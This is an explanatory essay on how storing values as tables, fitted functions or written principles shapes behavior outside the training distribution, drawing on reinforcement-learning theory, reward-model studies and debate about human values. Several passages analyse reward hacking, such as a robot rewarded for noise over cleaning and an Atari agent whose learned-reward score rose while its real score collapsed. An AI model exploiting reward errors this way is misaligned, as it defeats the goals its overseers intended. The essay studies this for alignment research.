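# How the format of a learned value representation shapes behavior outside the training distribution

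## Three ways to store what an agent values

A value representation is whatever an agent, or the people who train it, use to store how good states, actions or outcomes are. It may be a list of scores, a formula with fitted numbers, or a set of sentences. All three rest on a limited set of examples or descriptions, and the agent eventually meets situations unlike the data used to fit or test the representation. Researchers call these situations off-distribution. The format affects the scores they receive. Researchers have used mathematics, small simulated worlds and large language models to study how large that effect is compared with the effects of the training data and the underlying model.

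### Reward, value and policy

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical signal as it can. Sutton and Barto, in the field's standard textbook, define a policy as a mapping from states to the actions the agent takes in them. The reward is the number that arrives at each step, and it defines the goal. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect to accumulate from that state onward. A state with a low reward can have a high value because good states regularly follow it. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the formal version, which in simplified notation reads:

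V(s₀) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps under a given policy, E is the average over chance events, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The choice of format arises for both the reward function and the value function, since both assign numbers to states and must be stored. In a board game, the rules define the reward, so the agent only has to learn the value function. No rule defines how helpful a chatbot's answer is, so engineers train a reward function too, either from demonstrations (inverse reinforcement learning) or from people's judgments.

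More experience can correct a wrong value estimate, because the estimate eventually conflicts with the rewards the agent receives. A wrong learned reward isn't corrected this way, because training uses it as the standard. However, a value function depends on the policy, so it can become outdated even for familiar states when the policy changes, whereas a reward function does not. Arora and Doshi count this as an advantage of learning rewards, since a small change in the environment can make a policy useless, while the reward function may only need extending to the new states. The formats differ in how they extend to new states.

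### Tables, fitted functions and sentences

A tabular representation keeps one separate number for each state and shares nothing between states. Sutton and Barto illustrate it with noughts and crosses. Each board position has an entry, the estimated probability of winning from it. Won positions start at 1, lost and drawn ones at 0, and all others at 0.5. After most moves the program shifts the entry for the earlier position s a little toward the entry for the later position s′:

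V(s) ← V(s) + α[V(s′) − V(s)]

With α at 0.1, moving from a position valued at 0.5 to a won position raises the first position's entry to 0.55 and changes no other entry. A position that never comes up keeps its initial value of 0.5 however many games the program plays.

Tables are impractical for large problems. In *Reinforcement Learning*, an early survey, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore argue that tables need too much memory and waste experience, since similar states usually have similar values but a table learns each one separately. Backgammon, for example, has about 10²⁰ positions. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program from the 1990s used a neural network instead of a table, so it could play new positions using what it had learned about similar ones.

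Tesauro's network is an example of a parametric representation, a function of a state's features whose weights come from fitting to data. The simplest kind is a weighted sum:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Each φ measures one feature of the state, and each w sets how much that feature counts. One project used 24 such features to capture an expert pilot's preferences in flying a model helicopter. A neural network learns the features as well as the weights. Either way, every possible state gets a score, and changing a weight to fit one state changes the score of every other state that shares the feature. A table is the limiting case in which each state has its own feature.

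In a language-based representation, values are expressed in sentences, either as principles or criteria that a model reads and applies or as judgments that it reaches by generating text. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as computing a score S(P, Q, X), where P is a principle in ordinary language, Q is a prompt and X is a candidate response. One principle in the paper favors concise language without jargon, and another favors detail and illustrative examples. The model can rank the same two answers in opposite orders under these two principles without retraining. An ordinary reward model doesn't take a principle as input. It learns from records of which response people preferred, usually without their reasons, so its criterion stays implicit in the weights and may turn out to be something like length.

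However, a sentence can't score anything until a neural network reads it, so every language-based representation of this kind has a parametric one underneath. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, measured how much that network matters. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and had five open-weight models judge whether responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied. On 20 of the rules, the models' verdicts were split in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit, the figure was above 85%. These figures show that the text alone did not determine the verdict, though not that half the verdicts were wrong, since one differing verdict among the five was enough to count as a split. Instructing all five models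 to follow the same method of interpretation generally reduced disagreement on the five most contested rules, but the size of the reduction varied by rule.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that telling a model to be "just" gives little basis for predicting how it will act in an unfamiliar situation, beyond a general sense of what the word means. It proposes supplementing such principles with human decisions in varied cases, which amounts to combining formats.

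The wording of the principles still matters when the network stays the same. In a preliminary experiment, *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) compared principles that judge models wrote for themselves with a filtered set. On difficult chat comparisons, the filtered principles raised one judge's accuracy from 75.9% to 77.8% and another's from 64.0% to 68.0%. The filter kept principles whose scores matched the known right answers, so the gain is probably larger than a developer could expect without those answers.

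Training can also encode written values in a model's weights. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training on written principles, a model uses the principles to judge pairs of responses, and those judgments then serve as training data. The resulting model need not consult the principles that shaped it.

### A cleaning robot

A cleaning robot illustrates the differences. Its states have two features, the units of dirt removed (d) and the number of vases broken (v). Someone has rated the states (0,0), (1,0) and (2,0) as 0, 1 and 2. The true reward, which the learner does not know, is d − 2v. The robot now considers a plan that ends in state (5,3), where the true reward is 5 − 6 = −1, worse than doing nothing.

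| Format | Contents | Query | Result for (5,3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular | Three ratings | Look up the state | The default, for instance 0 |
| Parametric | One weight per feature | Multiply and add | 5, from the simplest linear fit |
| Language-based | "Remove dirt without breaking anything" | A model reads the sentence and the state | Rejection, from a competent reader |

The table has no entry for (5,3), so it returns the default its designer chose for missing entries. The linear rule returns 5 because no rated state contains a broken vase, which leaves the weight on vases at zero. Only the last of the three results is correct for the plan.

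The sentence mentions breakage and the ratings do not, so the reader had information that the other two formats lacked. We therefore can't credit that result to language itself. A fairer test would give a language model the same three ratings and ask about (5,3). If its answer included an objection to the vases, that objection would come from what the model had learned about vases in earlier training.

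The sentence has its own drawback because it gives the direction of the preference but not how much dirt justifies breaking a vase. State (5,1) has a true reward of 3 and state (2,0) a true reward of 2, so three more units of dirt justify one broken vase. A strict reader of "without breaking anything" would still reject (5,1).

### From comparisons to scores

People find it hard to give consistent numerical ratings to long pieces of text, and easier to say which of two they prefer. Most reward models for language models therefore learn from pairs. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, connects the pairs to scores:

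P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the cleaning robot's states (2,0) and (1,0) have scores 2 and 1, the model predicts that a person will prefer (2,0) with probability σ(1), or about 0.73. Fitting means adjusting the scores until the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. In the usual procedure, which Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, set out, the computer minimizes the average of −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs.

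The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, and a fitted reward has no natural zero. The formula also doesn't fix the format of r, which can be an entry in a table, a weighted sum or the output of a network. In current practice it is nearly always a network that began as a language model. The score can come from an added output layer (an explicit reward model), from the probabilities the model gives to a response (an implicit one) or from a verdict in words (a generative one). Researchers usually measure success by accuracy, the share of unseen pairs that the model ranks as people did.

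That one number reflects many factors. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, from a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, the annotator's culture and the interface the annotator used. When these factors vary together in the training pairs, it is impossible to tell from the data which of them produced the score. The robot's three ratings have the same problem.

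### Kinds of shift

"Off-distribution" covers several kinds of test that measure different things, and Razin and colleagues separate two of them. In a token-level shift, the test responses mean much the same as the training responses but use different tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The researchers produced such shifts by paraphrasing responses or translating them into French and Spanish. In a domain shift, the test material comes from a different kind of task, such as mathematics or code for a reward model trained on general chat. The label depends on both the training data and the test data. One set of mathematics problems was a domain shift for their chat-trained models and a token-level shift for their models trained on other mathematics.

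In both of those cases an experimenter picks the new material. Policy-induced shift comes from the training process itself, because an agent that seeks high scores changes which inputs the reward model has to score. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, work with the standard formula for it. When training rewards high scores but penalizes departures from a starting policy, the ideal result is

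new probability of x ∝ e^(r(x)/β) × old probability of x

where β sets how strongly the penalty holds the policy back. Suppose the untrained cleaning robot ends in (2,0) a thousand times as often as in (5,3), and the linear fit scores them 2 and 5. With β = 1, training multiplies the relative frequency of (5,3) by e³, about 20, and the state remains rare. With β = 0.3 the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the robot now ends among broken vases 22 times as often as in the clean, rated state. An error that hardly showed in the original data has taken over the behavior. For this reason Higuchi and colleagues judge a learned reward by the true reward its policy collects, and not by its average error on the original data.

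*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) reports an early example of this problem. Researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it on Atari games. The agent's score according to the reward model climbed while its actual game score collapsed.

In language tasks, a reward model must generalize to nearly everything it scores. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ responses of ten tokens. As the policy moves away from its starting point, the reward model has to extrapolate.

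### What else changes along with the format

Studies that compare formats rarely change only the format, and most often the pretraining differs too. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared reward models built on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. They cite two from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. When asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom." More broadly, Gemma-based models favored words about relationships, while Llama-based models favored words about achievement. This pattern held across ten leading reward models and reappeared when the researchers trained their own with identical data and settings. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found a related effect, that reward models slightly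 favor text from the language model they were built on. Two reward models of the same format can therefore disagree outside the training distribution because their base models differ. A language-based judge built on a stronger model than the numerical reward model it is compared with also has an advantage that comes from pretraining.

The data and the training objective may differ as well. For the cleaning robot, only one format's data included a warning about breakage. Differences in computation are easy to overlook. A judge that writes several hundred words of reasoning before its verdict uses far more computation per answer than a model that outputs one number, and might do better for that reason alone. When a policy is then trained on the scores, the learning algorithm and the method of sampling responses also obscure what the reward contributed, according to Pan and colleagues.

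Razin and colleagues use a nearly clean design, in which explicit and implicit reward models share the data, the loss and the starting language model, and differ only in how they compute the score. Both models are parametric, though, so the main comparison does not compare values stored as numbers with values stored as sentences. The model of Yu and colleagues takes written principles as input, but it also trains on ranked lists instead of pairs, learns by reinforcement learning and generates reasoning text before it scores. Its results alone cannot show how much the written principle contributed.

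## What theory predicts for states never seen in training

A learning algorithm fits a value representation through many small corrections. In each one, it compares a state's score with a target and adjusts the stored numbers to reduce the error. The adjustment may also change the scores of states that nobody rated, and for simple representations we can calculate by how much.

### How a correction at one state reaches another

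Suppose V(s) is the current score of state s, and δ is the error there, meaning the target minus the score. Gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to δ and to the effect of that parameter on V(s). The list of these effects is the gradient, ∇V(s). To a first approximation, the score of another state s′ then changes by

ΔV(s′) ≈ α · δ · [∇V(s′) · ∇V(s)]

where α is the step size. The bracket is an inner product: multiply the two gradients entry by entry and add up the results. It is large when both scores depend on the same parameters in the same way, and zero when they have no parameters in common. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, derive the formula for Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action in each state. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference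 Learning*, call the inner product interference, and theorists of neural networks know it as the neural tangent kernel. Razin and colleagues use the same quantity to analyze explicit and implicit reward models.

In a table, each state has its own parameter, so the inner product of two different states is always zero. Suppose the cleaning robot's scores all start at 0, α is 0.1, and someone gives a rating of 2 to the state (2,0), where two units of dirt have been removed and no vases broken. The table's entry for (2,0) rises to 0.2, and the entry for (5,3) stays at 0.

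In a linear rule, the gradient at a state is its list of features. The inner product of (2,0) and (5,3) is 2×5 + 0×3 = 10, so the same rating raises the score of (5,3) by 0.1 × 2 × 10 = 2. The score of (2,0) itself rises by only 0.8. The score of (5,3) rises more, even though nobody rated that state, because it has more of the first feature.

Neural networks fall between these cases. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) uses a matrix to record how an update at each state changes the score of every state. For a table, only the diagonal is nonzero, while for a function with a single parameter, all the rows are the same up to scale. A network can move between these extremes during training because its gradients change as its parameters do. The mathematics is simpler for a network of infinite width, where the inner products of gradients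 stay constant. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026) extends this result to value learning, where the data and the targets keep changing. Even with constant inner products, the choice and order of the data affected the final values.

### What a table's default makes an agent do

Training never updates the entry for an unvisited state, so the designer's default determines how the agent treats it. If the default is 0 and the robot always heads for the state with the highest score, it goes to (2,0), which has a score of 2. It correctly avoids (5,3), but because of the default score rather than the vases. For the same reason, it also avoids (3,0), even though that state's true reward of 3 is higher than that of any state in the ratings.

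With a default value of 10, every unrated state ranks above every rated one. The robot leaves the rated states immediately and has no basis for choosing between the unrated states (3,0) and (5,3).

High defaults are useful in value learning because they make an agent try everything, and disappointing results then bring the entries down. But the correction can be slow. If the robot keeps ending in (5,3) and receives the true reward of −1 each time, the first visit lowers the entry from 10 to 8.9. The entry takes 13 visits to fall below 2, and by then the robot has broken 39 vases. In a learned reward function, the entry would stay at 10 until someone rated the state.

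Achiam and colleagues point out that when a method estimates one state's value from the next state's value, the error from a wrong default can also spread to states the agent does visit.

### Features that never varied in the ratings

A linear rule has no separate default for each state, but something similar happens with each feature. Take the rule R = w₁d + w₂v, where d is the dirt removed and v the number of vases broken, and fit it to the ratings of (0,0), (1,0) and (2,0). The quantity to minimize is the sum of squared errors, Σ(w₁d + w₂v − rating)². Its slope with respect to w₂ is

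2 × Σ(w₁d + w₂v − rating) × v

Every rated state has v = 0, so this slope is always zero and w₂ never changes. The other weight, w₁, moves to 1. If both weights started at zero, the fitted rule is R = d, which gives (5,0) and (5,3) the same score of 5, so vases have no effect on the robot's choices.

Every rule with w₁ = 1 fits the ratings equally well, including the correct rule, whose weights are 1 and −2. Gradient descent from zero selects the fit whose weights have the smallest norm, √(w₁² + w₂²). The norm is 1 for the fitted rule and √5 for the correct one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves the general result for gradient descent in continuous time. The weights move only in directions that occur in the data, so if they reach a perfect fit, it is the minimum-norm fit.

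The scores for unseen states depend on the initial weights as well as the data. *Direction Matters* (2020) states the more general result that gradient descent finds the perfect fit closest to the initial weights. If w₂ starts at −2, it stays there and the rule correctly scores (5,3) as −1. If it starts at +1, broken vases raise the score, and (5,3) gets 8. The initial weight therefore acts like the default in a table, except that a single number applies to every state with a broken vase.

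This is one way pretraining can affect a reward model's behavior off-distribution. A reward model that began as a language model doesn't start from zero, so an earlier association between breakage and harm may survive if the preference data never affect it. Ridge regularization, a small penalty on large weights that engineers often add as a safeguard, can remove that association. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that with this penalty, gradient descent ends close to the minimum-norm fit wherever it began. In the robot's case, a correct initial weight of −2 would shrink to zero because no rating counteracts the penalty.

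### Features that varied together

A different error arises when a feature varies across the rated states, but only together with another feature. Suppose the robot also records the noise it makes, n, and that in the rated states n always equals the dirt removed, d. The ratings are 0 for d = n = 0, 1 for d = n = 1 and 2 for d = n = 2. Any rule R = w₁d + w₂n with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fits them perfectly.

Both weights start at zero and receive identical corrections at every step, so they end at 0.5 each. This is again the minimum-norm fit, with a norm of about 0.71 compared with 1 for the correct weights of 1 and 0. In a state with d = 0 and n = 10, the robot has run its motor loudly and cleaned nothing. This state scores 0.5×0 + 0.5×10 = 5, while quietly removing nine units of dirt scores only 4.5. An agent that seeks high scores would therefore choose making noise over cleaning. Unlike the robot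 in the vase example, which only failed to avoid damage, this one would pursue something worthless.

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, studied the same problem for functions of yes-or-no inputs. They withheld some combinations of inputs entirely from training and asked which of the many perfect fits to the training data a network learns. For several simple kinds of model, they proved that training leads to the lowest-degree fit, roughly the one that multiplies the fewest inputs together. When two inputs are always equal in training and the target is their sum, this fit gives them equal weight, as in the noise example.

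Their example of a vote among three people has a more worrying result. Each vote is +1 or −1, the target is the majority, and the first two voters never both vote against in the training data. The lowest-degree fit is

(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃) / 2

This formula gives the right answer for every combination in the data. Nothing in training ruled it out, because the data never included a case in which the first two voters opposed a proposal and the third supported it. In that case, the formula returns +1 and the proposal passes against the majority. Abbe and colleagues also observed the tendency toward low degree in encoder-only Transformers, but it can weaken under other conditions, including the one-directional attention that chat models use.

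The same reasoning applies approximately to larger networks, with gradients in place of hand-chosen features. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) predicts failure when a test input depends on gradient directions that the training data did not cover. In one experiment, a network trained on the digits 0 to 4 kept those digits well separated but did not form distinct groups for 5 to 9.

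### How neural networks continue beyond the data

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved what such a network does far from its training data. Choose any direction v from the origin and move out along it to the point tv. As t grows, the slope of the network's output f in that direction approaches a constant:

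[f((t + h)v) − f(tv)] / h → βᵥ for any h > 0

The difference from the constant shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, and the constant depends on the direction and the training data. The theorem covers two-layer networks of infinite width that start from random weights and are trained in infinitely small steps to minimize squared error. The accompanying experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths showed the same pattern, often just outside the range of the data. A straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the networks' predictions there.

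Linear extrapolation fits many plausible values poorly. Suppose removing d units of dirt is really worth √d, so that each extra unit matters less, and the ratings go up to d = 9. If a network continues at the slope √d has at that point, which is 1/6, it scores d = 100 at about 18, when the true value is 10. The error grows with d, so training a policy on these scores pushes it toward ever more cleaning. Xu and colleagues' networks failed to extrapolate several functions, including square roots, quadratics and cosines.

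The same paper shows that four well-chosen examples are enough for the idealized network to recover a linear function of two features everywhere. The examples must include a positive and a negative case along each of two perpendicular directions. Enough random examples also work if their distribution covers every direction from the origin. In the experiments, errors were much larger when one feature stayed constant, as the vase count does in the robot's ratings, or when features took only one sign.

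A network needs broader coverage than a linear rule. Accurate ratings of (1,0) and (0,1) determine both weights of a linear rule, but a ReLU network's slope can differ between regions, so it also needs examples on the other side of the origin. Counts of dirt and vases can't be negative, so the robot's data wouldn't meet the theorem's condition even if someone rated states with broken vases. Measuring each feature relative to its average would help, because the values could then be negative. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a network trained on data that doesn't meet it may still extrapolate correctly.

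The linear extrapolation comes from the architecture. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product*, extended the linear result to deeper networks and also studied networks that multiply the outputs of their units. Those networks extrapolate as polynomials, and the simplest of them can recover a quadratic function exactly from suitable examples. Two networks that fit the same ratings can therefore assign different values to states far from the training data because their units are connected differently.

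Large modern networks may not extrapolate linearly. Kang and colleagues found that when networks have high-dimensional inputs, their predictions tend toward a constant as the inputs become less familiar. This constant is close to the best single prediction for the training data as a whole. They observed this on eight datasets, with both image networks and Transformers. One likely reason is that normalization layers limit the size of the networks' internal signals. Reward models built on language models also have these layers, so Xu and colleagues' theorem is a weak guide to their behavior. If reward models follow the pattern Kang and colleagues found, they act more like a table that returns the average score for any input it doesn't contain.

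### Approximating well and generalizing well

The unseen states discussed so far lie in directions that the training data missed. Often, unseen states are scattered among familiar ones, and the question is how many ratings are needed to estimate their values. Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2022) answer this in *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning* using a quantity called the effective dimension.

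Take a problem with S states and a linear rule with k features. The features can express some assignments of values to states and not others. For each state i, consider the function eᵢ that is 1 at that state and 0 everywhere else, and let Peᵢ be the closest function that the features can express. If Peᵢ is nearly the same as eᵢ, the rule can change the score of state i almost without affecting any other state, so ratings elsewhere reveal little about it. The effective dimension is based on the worst case:

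d_eff = S × maxᵢ ‖Peᵢ‖²

where ‖Peᵢ‖² is the sum of the squared values of Peᵢ. For a table, Peᵢ equals eᵢ and d_eff equals S. For a rule with one feature that is the same everywhere, Peᵢ is 1/S at every state, so d_eff is 1. Counting features isn't enough, because a single feature that is nonzero at only one state also has an effective dimension of S.

Le Lan and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the fitted values that holds once the number of rated states reaches 8 × d_eff × ln(6k/p), where d_eff is the effective dimension, k is the number of features, and p is the accepted chance of failure. With 400 states and p = 0.05, a table needs about 34,500 ratings to meet this condition, while ten features with an effective dimension of 10 need about 570. The bound is conservative, and a rule may do well with far fewer ratings.

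The second part of the theorem covers approximation error, which more data can't reduce. A table can store any values, so its approximation error is zero. Ten features usually can't express the true values exactly, so some error remains. Adding features reduces this error but raises the effective dimension. In the robot's case, a rule that uses only dirt needs very few ratings, but it can't give a state a lower value because a vase is broken.

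The researchers tested the theory on several artificial environments with 400 states each, using features derived from how often an agent moves between states. They compared a square grid with a torus, which is the same grid with opposite edges joined. The two had almost the same approximation error for a given number of features, but the torus had a lower effective dimension. After training on 300 sampled states, the values learned for the torus were significantly more accurate. In a fully connected environment, a single feature gave the best result, and adding more made it worse.

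They also measured five agents on 60 Atari games. Agents with a lower effective dimension tended to score higher, and the two rankings matched. This is a correlation among agents that differ in many ways. Penalizing large feature values on 17 games lowered the effective dimension for much of training and raised average scores. But the penalty also kept the features from losing variety, so they couldn't tell whether the gain came from better generalization or better approximation.

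The main theorem assumes that the rated states are a random sample of all states, but the robot's ratings leave out every state with a broken vase. A low effective dimension reduces the number of ratings needed to fill random gaps, but it doesn't help when a whole kind of state is missing.

### Does a representation have to match the process behind the data?

In the results above, a linear rule extrapolates linear rewards, a polynomial network extrapolates polynomials, and each fails on the other's targets. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Exactness at Inference* that a model generalizes outside its training distribution only if its representation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. The parts of the representation, and the operations that combine them, must correspond to those of the process for every possible input. For data generated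 by squaring, a formula that squares its input meets this condition, but a network that approximates the curve with short straight pieces does not, however small its error on the data.

A model with the correct structure can still extrapolate wrongly. Rocha and colleagues distinguish representability, whether the model can express the process, from observability, whether the data determine which version of it is correct. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but training data that cover only three teeth don't determine the other forty-seven. The robot's mistake about vases is a failure of observability. Its linear rule has the right form for d − 2v, but the ratings don't determine the weight on v.

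The paper's main experiment uses the function sin(x² + y²), with 1,200 training points from a limited range of distances from the origin. Networks made of sine units, which suit the target, had a training error 6 to about 100 times lower than a ReLU network's. Outside that range, their error was still about half the ReLU network's and above 1, for a function whose values lie between −1 and 1. A search over mathematical expressions found the formula itself and was almost perfectly accurate at many of those distances. It succeeded partly because the researchers had included the sine function among its building blocks. When they removed it, the search returned a wrong formula.

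Another experiment shows that a network matching part of the target's structure can extrapolate worse than one matching none of it. The target depended only on distance from the origin, and one group of networks received that distance directly. These networks were accurate at unfamiliar angles, where only the distance calculation mattered. At unfamiliar distances, their error was 4.88, about twice that of ordinary networks.

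These experiments support the criterion for exact extrapolation in small, noise-free problems, but Rocha and colleagues say it is not a theorem. It is too strong as a claim about all generalization. They describe a network that applies what it learned about relations to new graphs without computing those relations exactly. An agent also often needs only to rank its options correctly. If the robot's rule were d − 2.2v, it would still reject (5,3) and still prefer (5,1) to (2,0), as the true reward requires. The inexact weight eventually causes a mistake, as in the state (201,100), where the true reward is 1 but the rule returns −19. An approximate rule is therefore safe within a limited range, and exactness matters most for agents that go far beyond it.

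### When nobody knows the true structure

Applying the criterion directly means comparing a representation with a known process. This is possible for a sine curve, but nobody has a formula for human values to compare with a reward model. Training data can't identify the process either, because, as *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) points out, infinitely many processes agree within any limited range of data and diverge outside it. In its example, a ninth-degree polynomial differs from the sine function by less than 0.01 between −π and π, but at 2π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 12.

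Rocha and colleagues propose a partial remedy. In their main experiment, the correct formula fitted the data about thirty orders of magnitude better than its nearest rival, so the training data alone were enough to tell when the search had found it. Human preference data are unlikely to show such a clear gap. People disagree with one another and sometimes contradict themselves, and the Bradley-Terry model treats every choice as partly random. Two different accounts of what people value could therefore fit the data equally well within the noise.

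A representation that exactly matches the process that generated its training data would still get the values wrong. That process is the annotators' behavior, including their haste and their preference for long answers, so the representation would predict their ratings perfectly in new situations and reproduce their mistakes.

The criterion is more useful for finding faults. Without knowing the true values, a developer can still list the features that never varied in the training data, or always varied together, and treat the model's scores along those directions as products of its starting point. The developer can also check whether the architecture fits modest assumptions about values. For example, if the benefit of some good levels off, a model that extrapolates in a straight line will eventually overstate it.

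### What the criterion implies for written rules

Written rules seem well suited to meeting the criterion, because a rule can apply to things that nobody listed. Rocha and colleagues use the example that a parent of a parent is a grandparent. A program that executes this rule correctly identifies the grandparents in a new family once it has the facts about who is whose parent. Similarly, the rule "reject any plan that breaks an object" covers lamps as well as vases, even if every example involved vases.

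The rule's advantage depends on what carries it out. According to Rocha and colleagues, a result inherits the limits of every fitted component used to compute it. If the robot has a reliable counter of broken objects, a program can check that the count is zero, and the check works equally well for three objects or three thousand. If a neural network decides from a camera image whether something is broken, the rule is only as reliable as the network is on unfamiliar images. The disagreement among the five models that He and colleagues tested suggests that using a language model to read the rule adds another fitted component. By this criterion, a principle that a language model interprets is still a fitted representation, although the model's pretraining may cover far more situations than a set of ratings does.

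A program that executes a rule exactly will still make mistakes if the rule is wrong. If the rule rejects every breakage, the program will wrongly reject (5,1), as a strict reader would, and make the same mistake in every similar case. Such errors are easier to find and fix than an error in a fitted weight, because a person can read the rule and change it, while the error in the weight may stay hidden until the agent reaches a state that exposes it.

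The two approaches may suit different parts of a judgment. In a comparison cited by Rocha and colleagues, Li and colleagues trained models with the same architecture on the same abstract puzzles, some to write a program that computes the answer and others to predict the answer directly. Writing programs worked better for precise calculation and for combining several concepts, while direct prediction worked better for looser perceptual concepts. In the robot's case, this would favor an explicit rule for trading off dirt against vases and a trained network for recognizing a broken vase.

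## Arguments that values are, or are not, stored in words

People can often judge situations that nobody prepared them for, so the way they store values is indirect evidence about how a value's format affects behavior outside the training distribution. Beren Millidge, who works on neuroscience and machine learning, argued in 2023 that most human values are linguistic concepts and people acquire them much as a language model learns from text.

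The debate that followed mixes three claims: that people can express their values in words, that they store them in words, and, most ambitiously, that storing values in words makes them extend well to new cases. None of these implies the others. A cyclist can describe how to keep a bicycle upright without storing the skill as a description. A value stored in words can extend badly, as "without breaking anything" did when the cleaning robot had to weigh one vase against a lot of dirt.

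### Millidge's account

Millidge presents the account as speculative and expects many of its details to be wrong. It starts from the cortex, most of which learns by predicting its own input, without rewards or labels (unsupervised learning). Its language areas learn from speech and writing and form a latent space, an internal map in which related concepts lie close together.

Concepts such as justice and kindness are prominent on this map because people constantly talk about right and wrong and judge one another, and parents teach their children what is good. Anyone predicting what others will say needs a concept of what those people approve of. So far, this concept only describes what others approve of and doesn't influence how whoever has it acts.

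Moral concepts come to influence behavior through reward. Praise and blame tend to follow acts that people describe in moral terms, so the brain's dopamine system learns to expect reward when a moral concept applies. The concept then shapes behavior in two ways. Reward strengthens particular habits of acting and thinking, and people imitate what others do and endorse by asking themselves what they should do and acting on their predictive model's output.

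Hunger and pain would normally override the concepts people learn from their culture. But people in rich countries rarely face either, so many of their decisions depend on those concepts rather than on basic drives.

Millidge's evidence is a list of facts that a fixed utility function, which assigns each outcome a fixed score, explains badly. People change their values after a conversation, hold contradictory values, act against the values they profess and often don't know what they want. Millidge's account explains these facts, but so would any account in which people learn their values piecemeal, with or without language.

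### What the account predicts about new cases

Millidge describes a parametric representation, in the sense used for the cleaning robot. The brain fits a reward model that takes positions in the latent space as its features. Language supplies these features, but the reward model does the scoring, rather than any sentence.

A simplified example shows how such values would extend to new concepts. Suppose concept A lies at (1, 0) on the map, and a person has learned from experience that A is worth 1. The minimum-norm linear fit has weights of 1 and 0. It gives concept B, at (0.8, 0.6), a value of 0.8, although the person has no experience of B. If newspapers keep mentioning B together with A, the predictive model moves B closer to A, say to (0.96, 0.28), and B's value rises to 0.96 even though nothing good has come of B.

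Millidge uses this mechanism to explain why logically unrelated political opinions go together, and why propaganda works by repetition. On this account, people would have an opinion on almost any new case, but it would depend on what their culture associates with the case. Habits complicate this because they can outlast the values that produced them. Someone who has given up an ideology may still judge people as they did when they held it.

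Millidge saw tentative signs of the same mechanism in ChatGPT in 2023, which would write a heroic song about Joe Biden but not about Donald Trump. The feedback data were confidential, but Millidge doubted that they contained any such songs and guessed that the model had learned a general association between party and approval.

*When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the transcript of a later talk by Millidge, argues that language models can learn a culture's values from its writings. Each generation has to teach its values to children who are born without them, so the writings must contain those values in learnable form. This is hopeful for AI because learning values from text is easier than reproducing the brain's reward circuits.

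The talk also describes moral rules as shortcuts. "Do not steal" saves people from working out when theft would benefit them, and it serves them well when they have roughly equal power and will meet again. A model that learns the rule from text may not learn these conditions, because the sentence doesn't include them. The model could then keep applying the rule where it no longer serves its purpose, or drop it where it still does.

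### Words or concepts

Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain's reward circuits might inform AI safety, objected to the emphasis on words. Many words have several meanings, and people can easily value one without valuing the others. Some people struggle to put their values into words, and people differ in how much inner speech they have. Byrnes saw no reason to prefer words to other concepts in a theory of human beings, but he was open to the idea that linguistic concepts are enough to point a language model at the right things.

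Millidge agreed that values are not stored as literal words. He had meant "linguistic" to refer to abstract representations in the cortex, which language shapes and mostly matches. This concession narrows the thesis considerably, to the claim that people store values as concepts, many of which they acquired through language.

*What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, uses honesty to illustrate the difference. One person trying to be honest checks whether they can fully endorse a statement, another considers whether the listener might take it to mean something stronger, and a third looks for rigorous support. An agent that stored only "be honest" could not tell which of these to do. The talk proposes "values cards," short texts that spell out what a person pays attention to. The cards suggest that people can express these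 finer distinctions if they use more than one word.

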